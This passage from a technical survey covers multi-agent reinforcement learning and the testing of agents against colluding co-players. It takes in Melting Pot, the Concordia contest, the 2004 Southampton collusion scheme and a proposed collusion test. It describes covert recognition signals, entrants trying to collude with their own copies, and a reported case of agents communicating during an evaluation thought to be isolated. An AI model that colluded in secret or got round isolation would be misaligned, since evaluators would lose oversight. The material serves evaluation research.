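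Something similar can be worked out for the coin game by treating Ann and Ben as a single opponent. Suppose they play separately, as in training, with probability $p$, and otherwise act as partners who know the agent's policy. An agent that shows heads with probability $h$, where $h$ is at least 1/2, does worst when the partners both show tails. Its average payoff in dollars is then

$$p\,(1.2h-0.96)\;-\;2(1-p)\,h$$

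This rises with $h$ when $1.2p$ is greater than $2(1-p)$, which means $p$ is above 62.5%. So the agent should keep showing heads unless it expects to meet partners in more than three games out of eight, in which case it should toss fairly. If an agent can't tell whom it is facing, adding a few coalitions to its training may not change its policy.

Extending the method to two partners would be much harder in poker, because the unrestricted part of the opponent would be a team that plans together but cannot share its cards. This raises the hard problem that Celli and Gatti analysed.

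### Learning to adapt during play

Johanson and colleagues also combined four prepared responses in a program that shifted towards whichever was winning, so it could adapt only by choosing among those four. Against two programs that had not been used to prepare it, the combination of restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium policy did, while a combination of best responses did badly.

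In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work out whom they were facing as they played. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma in which two players choose to cooperate or defect in each of 100 rounds. In any one round, a player always scores higher by defecting.

Each learning agent played half its games with another learner and half with a simple program chosen at random. Each program had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent was not told which co-player it had, so it had to infer this from the moves. Its policy was a sequence model, a neural network that takes in everything that has happened in the game so far, so the agent could change its behaviour within a game while its weights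 stayed fixed.

Learners trained in this mixed pool came to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting if the pool lacked the simple programs, or if they received their co-player's identity or policy at the start. The agents therefore learned to cooperate only when their co-players varied and they had to work out whom they were playing.

The researchers then studied the process in stages. An agent trained only with the simple programs quickly learned to find a best response to each during a game. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, exploiting the frozen agent's tendency to adapt. It steered the frozen agent into cooperating on unfair terms and got a larger share of the reward. When two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, until both mostly cooperated. Weis and colleagues conclude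 that the same pressures operate at once in the mixed pool.

Adaptation can therefore create a weakness as well as remove one, because a co-player can exploit the way an agent learns. The experiment has only two players, so it doesn't show whether an adaptive agent could cope with a coalition. It also doesn't cover three-player zero-sum games, where two learners who discovered how to cooperate would be an alliance against the third. Hughes and colleagues' agents needed contracts to form such alliances, and it would be interesting to know whether agents trained in a mixed pool could form them without contracts.

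### Preparing for unreliable partners

An agent can also fail with new partners because it has learned to leave the work to someone else. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Two players each receive 1 if at least one of them does a task, and each player who does it loses 0.4. A player whose partner always works gets 1 by doing nothing and 0.6 by helping. But if the partner works less than 60% of the time, helping is better. Training with a diligent partner gives an idle agent no incentive to learn to help when a partner works less often.

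To discourage such habits, Qu and colleagues train each agent against an imaginary adversary that changes the co-players' behaviour for the worse. The adversary pays a penalty for moving too far from what the co-players really do. The agent's risk-adjusted payoff is

$$U_i^{\tau}(x_i,x_{-i}) \;=\; \min_{p}\left[\,U_i(x_i,p)+\tfrac1\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p,x_{-i})\right]$$

where $x_i$ is the agent's policy, $x_{-i}$ is the co-players' actual behaviour, $U_i$ is the agent's ordinary average payoff, and $p$ is the adversary's alternative. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when $p$ and $x_{-i}$ are the same and grows as they move apart. A small $\tau$ makes even slight changes expensive for the adversary, while a very large one brings the agent close to paranoia. (The planner in Diplodocus similarly stayed close to human play, but there the penalty applied to the players' own moves.)

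In this formula, $p$ can be any distribution over combinations of co-player actions, so the adversary can make Ann and Ben coordinate. In the coin game with $\tau=1$, the worst $p$ for an agent that always shows heads is:

| Ann and Ben show | In training | Chosen by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 64% | 61% |
| One of each | 32% | 11% |
| Two tails | 4% | 28% |

Two players choosing independently could not produce the last column. The agent would lose 45 cents a round against it, and adding back the 40-cent penalty gives a risk-adjusted payoff of −5 cents. At this level of caution, heads is still the agent's best choice. With $\tau=2$, the agent would show heads about 85% of the time, and with larger values its play would be closer to a fair toss. Unlike paranoid search, the method weights coalitions by how closely they resemble ordinary play.

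Qu and colleagues turned this into a training algorithm, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), and compared it with PPO agents that each learned independently. In a game based on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, agents shared 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot. Each agent lost 0.2 points for every move it made and 2 for a collision. In every PPO pair, one agent ended up working while the other avoided moving. When two idle agents from different pairs were put together, they got very little done. In SRPO pairs, both agents worked. They scored higher in training than the PPO agents, and their scores stayed about the same with new partners.

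In Tag, two chasers try to catch a runner. SRPO did slightly worse than independent PPO in training but much better with an unfamiliar partner or runner. It also held up better with new partners in a four-player version of Hanabi. In the fourth test, pairs of language models debated school mathematics problems, and an answer counted as correct only if both models got it right. SRPO raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points for five of the six pairings of different models, and from 71.1% to 84.8% for the sixth.

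None of these experiments tested an agent against a coalition. Overcooked and the debates had only two players, and in Hanabi everyone shares the same score. In tag, two chasers work together against a runner, but Qu and colleagues trained the chasers and kept the runner's policy fixed. The runner was therefore the one in the position of a fixed agent facing a coalition.

### Adding coalitions to the pool

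Training with a varied pool of co-players who act alone can still help an agent against some coalitions. If Ann and Ben both switch permanently to tails, an adaptive agent that has met players who favour tails could recognise the change and stop losing. The agent would have less reason to expect Ben to wait until it has spent its cash and then sell Ann a street cheaply. To prepare the agent for that, a trainer would have to put Ann and Ben in the pool as a pair and reward them for their combined results. The pair would also need to keep learning as the agent improved, or the agent would only learn to beat one more fixed opponent.

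PSRO could be extended in this way. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) cites Team-PSRO, a variant that uses cooperative reinforcement learning to approximate TMECor, the coordinated team equilibrium from the poker calculations, in large team games. The pool might not need many pairs, since a team in six-card Leduc poker won nearly all it could with three joint plans. However, the most damaging plans would change with the agent's policy.

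An agent trained with both kinds of co-players would also have to learn to tell them apart, or use a single policy for both. Telling them apart is fairly easy in the coin game. When Ann and Ben choose separately, they differ in 32% of rounds, so the chance that they match ten times in a row is only about 2%. If they are following a shared sequence, they always match. But the agent gains nothing from knowing this, because heads is still its best choice. In Monopoly, recognising a partnership early could help much more, since the agent could keep enough cash to pay the rent.

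## Testing agents with co-players they have not met

Creating a test game from scratch takes about as much work as writing a new computer game. Putting new players into an existing game is much quicker and still produces a new test, because an agent's co-players are part of its environment.

### Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a set of tests on this idea in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They call a game without its players a substrate. The agents being tested are the focal agents, and they play with a background population of programs they never met in training. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario. Developers may train focal agents in the substrate by any method and for any length of time, but never in the scenarios. Training stops before the test, although an agent with a memory can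 still respond to what it has seen during a game.

In visitor scenarios, background players outnumber focal agents, often to test whether a newcomer can pick up the majority's conventions. In resident scenarios, focal agents are the majority, which tests whether their way of cooperating still works with a few strangers present. A third kind of scenario uses copies of one focal agent as all the players, to show what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. The main score is the average reward per focal agent.

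*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a visitor scenario in which four focal agents join twelve background players in a field of 348 berry plants. The visitors get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, but the background players keep planting green. A plant ripens faster when more of the field is its colour. The table, calculated from the game's ripening formula, shows how many berries the field would produce per 100 steps while all the plants are unripe, and how many points those berries would be worth to a visitor.

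| Field | Berries | Points to a visitor |
|---|---|---|
| A third of each colour | 20 | 27 |
| Three-quarters green, a quarter red | 38 | 42 |
| All green | 61 | 61 |
| All red | 61 | 121 |

The visitors would do best in an all-red field, but four players cannot outplant twelve. They do worse by keeping a quarter of the field red than by accepting green. Because the majority plants green, the visitors earn half of what they could have, even though nobody has conspired against them.

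The 2021 release had 21 substrates, with two to sixteen players each, and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues trained agents in groups, each for a billion steps. Many scored well with the agents they had trained with but badly in the scenarios. Some had trained on the group's average reward instead of their own. In two coordination games, these agents did about as well as selfish ones in training but scored closer to random play with unfamiliar players. They had learned only to cooperate, so players who defected could exploit them. But in a game where someone has to clean a shared river, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than chance.

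*Melting Pot 2.0* expanded the set to over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. The simplest of the three learning methods went from last in 2021 to first, which Agapiou and colleagues credit mainly to an added component that rescales rewards. Agents still scored close to random play in several groups of games. In one cooking scenario, an agent that moved at random beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of the competent background players. These results describe the methods of 2021 and 2022, and the researchers presented them as rough baselines.

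### Can the background players gang up?

Melting Pot randomly draws a policy for each seat separately, so two policies that work well together would rarely meet in a varied population. But the format would still allow a coalition, because a background population could consist entirely of policies that work well together.

Some scenarios come close to testing collusion against a focal agent. In two of the games, four background players who share a reward face another team of four. One group of background players learned to wait where their opponents re-enter the game and attack them there. But under the rules, everyone knows who is on which team, and a focal agent always has teammates of its own.

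In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, one focal agent joins seven background players who cooperate until partners have defected on them twice, then defect on everyone. If the focal agent starts defecting, the retaliation soon spreads to the whole group. The focal agent then faces seven hostile players, although they have no agreement and are also hurting each other. The 2021 release left out communication games, so its background players could signal only through their moves.

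### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to language models. Concordia is a text-based simulation in which agents say what they want to do and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. Twenty-five teams submitted agents to a contest in autumn 2024. Each team wrote the code that managed its agent's memory, reasoning and prompts, but all the agents ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a better one.

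In the five substrates, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated a defensive alliance, and reality-show contestants played social dilemmas. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on 14 held-out ones with different settings, background players and numbers of players. The organisers ran both visitor and resident scenarios.

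Scores ran from 0 to 1, the lowest and highest theoretically possible in each scenario, and averaged 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

The organisers used Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses, for the main ranking. The five highest-rated agents and the baseline then played each other.

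| Agent | Elo in held-out scenarios | Elo among the final six |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Super agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

MegaMind led the first ranking but came last among the final six, below the baseline. Part of the change could be noise, because only 26 Elo points separated first from fifth in the first ranking. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means the stronger player wins about 54% of the time. Three other ranking methods, based on voting rules, put MegaMind fourth in the final but gave the same top three as Elo. So an agent's rank depended on which other agents were in the game, even when all of them ran on the same language model.

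Smith and colleagues acknowledge that 14 text-only scenarios and one language model cover little of what agents may encounter. The model sometimes failed to produce meaningful output. Several participants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, which suggests overfitting.

Background players in Concordia can talk, so they could coordinate much more easily than those in Melting Pot. But the organisers chose most of them to give the focal agent a chance to cooperate. The players included naive altruists, stubborn characters and players who cooperated if others did, along with some uncooperative groups. Smith and colleagues describe no group that joined forces against the focal agent. The contest also counted a successful strike as cooperation, though it could also be seen as collusion against the boss.

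Some entrants considered collusion. In a resident scenario, most of the players are copies of the focal agent, so an agent that recognises its copies can cooperate with them. Secret AIgent tried to detect its copies for this purpose, and Sherlock looked for potential colluders and changed strategy if it found them. Both finished below the baseline. To prevent a team from entering several cooperating agents, the rules disqualified multiple entries from one participant and entries that overlapped significantly.

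### The 2004 prisoner's dilemma contest

An earlier contest, held in 2004 to mark the 20th anniversary of a famous tournament, shows why such a rule matters. Every program played every other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the contest ranked them by total points. In each round, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its team had won with a solution that let programs "collude, rather than compete with each other".

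The team entered many programs that recognised each other by a fixed sequence of 5 to 10 opening moves, according to *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018). One program then always defected as the master, while the other sacrificed its own score by always cooperating. The programs defected against outsiders to keep the outsiders' scores down, as a 2004 discussion, *TFT KO'd by TSG in IPD*, explains. There are 1,024 possible ten-move sequences, so few outsiders would play the right one by accident.

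In a game of 200 rounds, a master gets 1,000 points from a helper, compared with 600 from an honest partner who cooperates throughout. The helper gets nothing, so the pair totals 1,000 points, while two honest cooperators would total 1,200. The team accepts the lower total to move its masters up the ranking.

Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the results:

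| Place | Program | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN (Southampton) | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS (Southampton) | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL (Southampton) | 110,511 |
| 4 | GRIM | 100,611 |
| 5 | OTFT | 100,604 |
| 6 | ADEPT | 96,291 |

Accounts of the contest agree that Southampton took the top three places but differ on the number of entries. Slany and Kienreich, who entered their own programs, and *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* both give a total of 223. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) gives 233, which may be a misprint. The last two sources say that Southampton submitted 60 programs. Slany and Kienreich count 112 in its group but are not sure that all of them colluded.

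The scores fit 60 programs better than 112. GRIM cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the game, so it would have got about 200 points from each program that always defected against it. If 112 programs did this, GRIM must have averaged about 705 points against the other 111. Mutual cooperation would have given it 600, well below that average, and it could get more only from opponents that kept cooperating after it started defecting. If 60 programs always defected against it, GRIM needed to average 544 against the rest, which is much more plausible.

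The colluding programs probably also changed the ranking of the programs that didn't collude. OTFT, Slany and Kienreich's own program, sometimes tries to restore cooperation after a series of defections, and so loses points against an opponent that never stops defecting. GRIM never tries to restore cooperation, and it finished seven points ahead of OTFT. Slany and Kienreich attribute GRIM's good result largely to the number of Southampton programs.

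### Was it cheating?

*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* quotes the objection that the scheme violated the spirit of the game, in which the two prisoners cannot communicate. But the organisers allowed each team to enter several programs, and Slany and Kienreich report that the call for participation explicitly permitted programs that cooperate with each other.

They had entered colluding groups too. The organisers admitted only one of the more than 10,000 clones in one group. They calculate that with 100 more helpers ADEPT, the master of another of their groups, would have come first with 196,291 points, ahead of StarSN on 137,057. They also entered two colluding programs under an invented name, apparently without the organisers noticing. The effectiveness of a limit of one entry per person therefore depends on how well the organisers check who is entering.

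The economist John Quiggin, commenting on the blog post *Iterated PD* (2004), argued that Southampton's win depended on how the tournament was scored, since the masters took the top places thanks to the helpers' sacrifices and the team's average score was apparently low. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism* adds that the scheme fails in evolutionary contests because low-scoring programs die out and the masters soon run out of helpers. Southampton had a good case that it had followed the rules, but the ranking was a badly distorted measure of how well a single program plays, because a master's total depended heavily on how many helpers its team had entered.

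Slany and Kienreich also show how easily an investigator can suspect the wrong players. In a separate 2005 league that allowed only one program per team, a program called APavlov narrowly beat OTFT. Two of the lowest-scoring programs had let APavlov exploit them, which looked like collusion. But those two programs had behaved similarly towards OTFT, and Slany and Kienreich knew they had not arranged that. They concluded that APavlov and OTFT had probably both triggered this behaviour by accident while trying to repair cooperation. They also argue that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible set of programs, whether they are colluding.

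### A test for collusion

An evaluator who supplies the colluders knows who they are and can concentrate on what they do to the agent. The test described here is a proposal, though it borrows several parts from published work. Two players, Ann and Ben, train as partners against the agent, and the evaluator varies four things that could help them. In Monopoly, for example:

| Feature | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
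| Communication | Players see only each other's moves | Ann and Ben can send private messages |
| Transfers | Trades must be close to list price | Players can trade at any price |
| Recognition | Names and seats change every game | Ann and Ben know which player is their partner |
| Shared reward | Each gains only from their own wins | Each gains when either of them wins |

The evaluator can start with all four features on and turn off one at a time, instead of testing all 16 combinations. The features depend on each other. Ben's cheap sale of Tennessee Avenue needed transfers, recognition and a reason to help Ann, but no messages. Sharing rewards without recognition would achieve little, since Ben would not know whom to help.

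The evaluator should retrain Ann and Ben for each combination. If the evaluator only cuts off their messages after training, they may do badly because they learned to rely on messages, even though they could have learned to manage without them.

Recognition and communication are hard to turn off completely. Southampton's programs identified each other from their opening moves alone, so giving Ann and Ben new names and seats might not stop them from recognising each other. The evaluator can replay a game with Ann's early moves changed, and if Ben then stops helping her, those moves were probably a signal. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had communicated during the July evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, although their evaluators assumed they were isolated. Evaluators therefore have to check that isolation works.

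### Separating collusion from skill

Suppose the agent wins 70% of 1,000 games against its training opponents and 50% of 1,000 games with Ann and Ben at the table. If the games are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{1000}+\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1000}} \;\approx\; 0.021$$

The win rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 24, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 games in each condition, the interval would be about 7 to 33.

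But Ann and Ben may simply be better players. In a four-player game between equals, any two of them already win half the games between them. The evaluator therefore needs a third condition with opponents who are just as skilled but play separately. Here is an invented set of results:

| Share of wins | Training opponents | Skilled, separate | Skilled, colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 70% | 55% | 50% |
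| Ann and Ben together | 20% | 33% | 42% |
| Fourth player | 10% | 12% | 8% |

In this case, stronger opponents account for 15 of the 20 points and collusion for only five. The standard error of those five points is 2.2, so the collusion effect could be from about half a point to more than nine. Ann and Ben's combined gain from colluding is clearer, because it is nine points with a similar standard error. It is larger because they also took wins from the fourth player. Leibo and colleagues recommend recording the background players' average reward and how equally they share it. Here the evaluator would also need to record the partners' results separately from the fourth player's.

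Making the separate opponents equally skilled is difficult, because training for a joint reward may change how well a player does alone. One solution is to swap partners between separately trained pairs, as Lanctot and colleagues did. The agent plays some games against Ann and Ben and others against Ann and a member of a different pair. The swapped partners were trained the same way and still share their rewards, but they have not learned to work together. If the agent does worse against the original pairs, their coordination is the likely cause. The difference may understate the harm from coordination, since pairs with similar training could develop compatible habits.

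Several pairs of co-players are necessary because 1,000 games against one pair are weak evidence of how the agent would do against others. Suppose the agent's true win rate varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 8 points. If it plays 100 games against each of ten pairs and wins 50% overall, the standard error of that win rate is about 3 points. Pooling the games and ignoring the variation between pairs would give 1.6 points.

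### What to measure

| Measure | How to obtain it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Win rate with separate opponents minus win rate with colluding ones | Proposed; GNOME, the Monopoly simulator, compares win rates before and after a novelty |
| Detection delay | Number of games between the start of collusion and the agent's signal | The signal comes from GNOME |
| False alarms | Signals when nobody is colluding | Proposed use of the same signal |
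| Recovery | Win rate late in a series, compared with the best achievable | The late win rate comes from GNOME; the comparison is proposed |
| Willingness to collude | How often the agent proposes, accepts and keeps collusive deals | Proposed; Vending-Bench Arena offers examples |

Evaluators should report the average detection delay with the share of coalitions the agent missed. An agent that detects one coalition in ten after a single game and never detects the rest has an average delay of one game if the evaluator counts only detected coalitions.

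To count false alarms, the evaluator needs some series in which nothing changes and others in which skilled players who act independently replace the co-players. In the second kind, the agent should report a change but not collusion, so the evaluator should ask for the two signals separately. Ideally, the evaluator also measures how many games the agent loses because of a false alarm.

An agent's recovery is hard to judge without knowing how well any player could do in its seat. To estimate this, Leibo and colleagues trained agents called exploiters directly in the test scenarios. Suppose an agent's win rate is 55% against skilled players acting independently, falls to 45% when they start to collude, and then rises to 50%, while an exploiter trained against the same colluders wins 53%. The agent has regained five of the eight percentage points that were clearly available. The remaining two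 points, between 53% and the original 55%, may be beyond any player's reach, or the exploiter may have trained badly. In some Melting Pot scenarios, exploiters did no better than random play, so their scores are only a lower bound on what is possible.

For the last measure, the agent plays in Ben's place. Ann offers it deals that would help them both at a third player's expense, such as a cheap street now for a payment later, and the evaluator records which deals the agent proposes, accepts and keeps. Ann should also offer it ordinary trades that don't depend on a partnership, because an agent that refuses those too may be bad at trading. An agent that trained only with players acting for themselves may also refuse a collusive deal because it hasn't learned what the deal is worth. To check this, the evaluator could train the agent further with a willing partner and see whether it starts to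 accept such deals.
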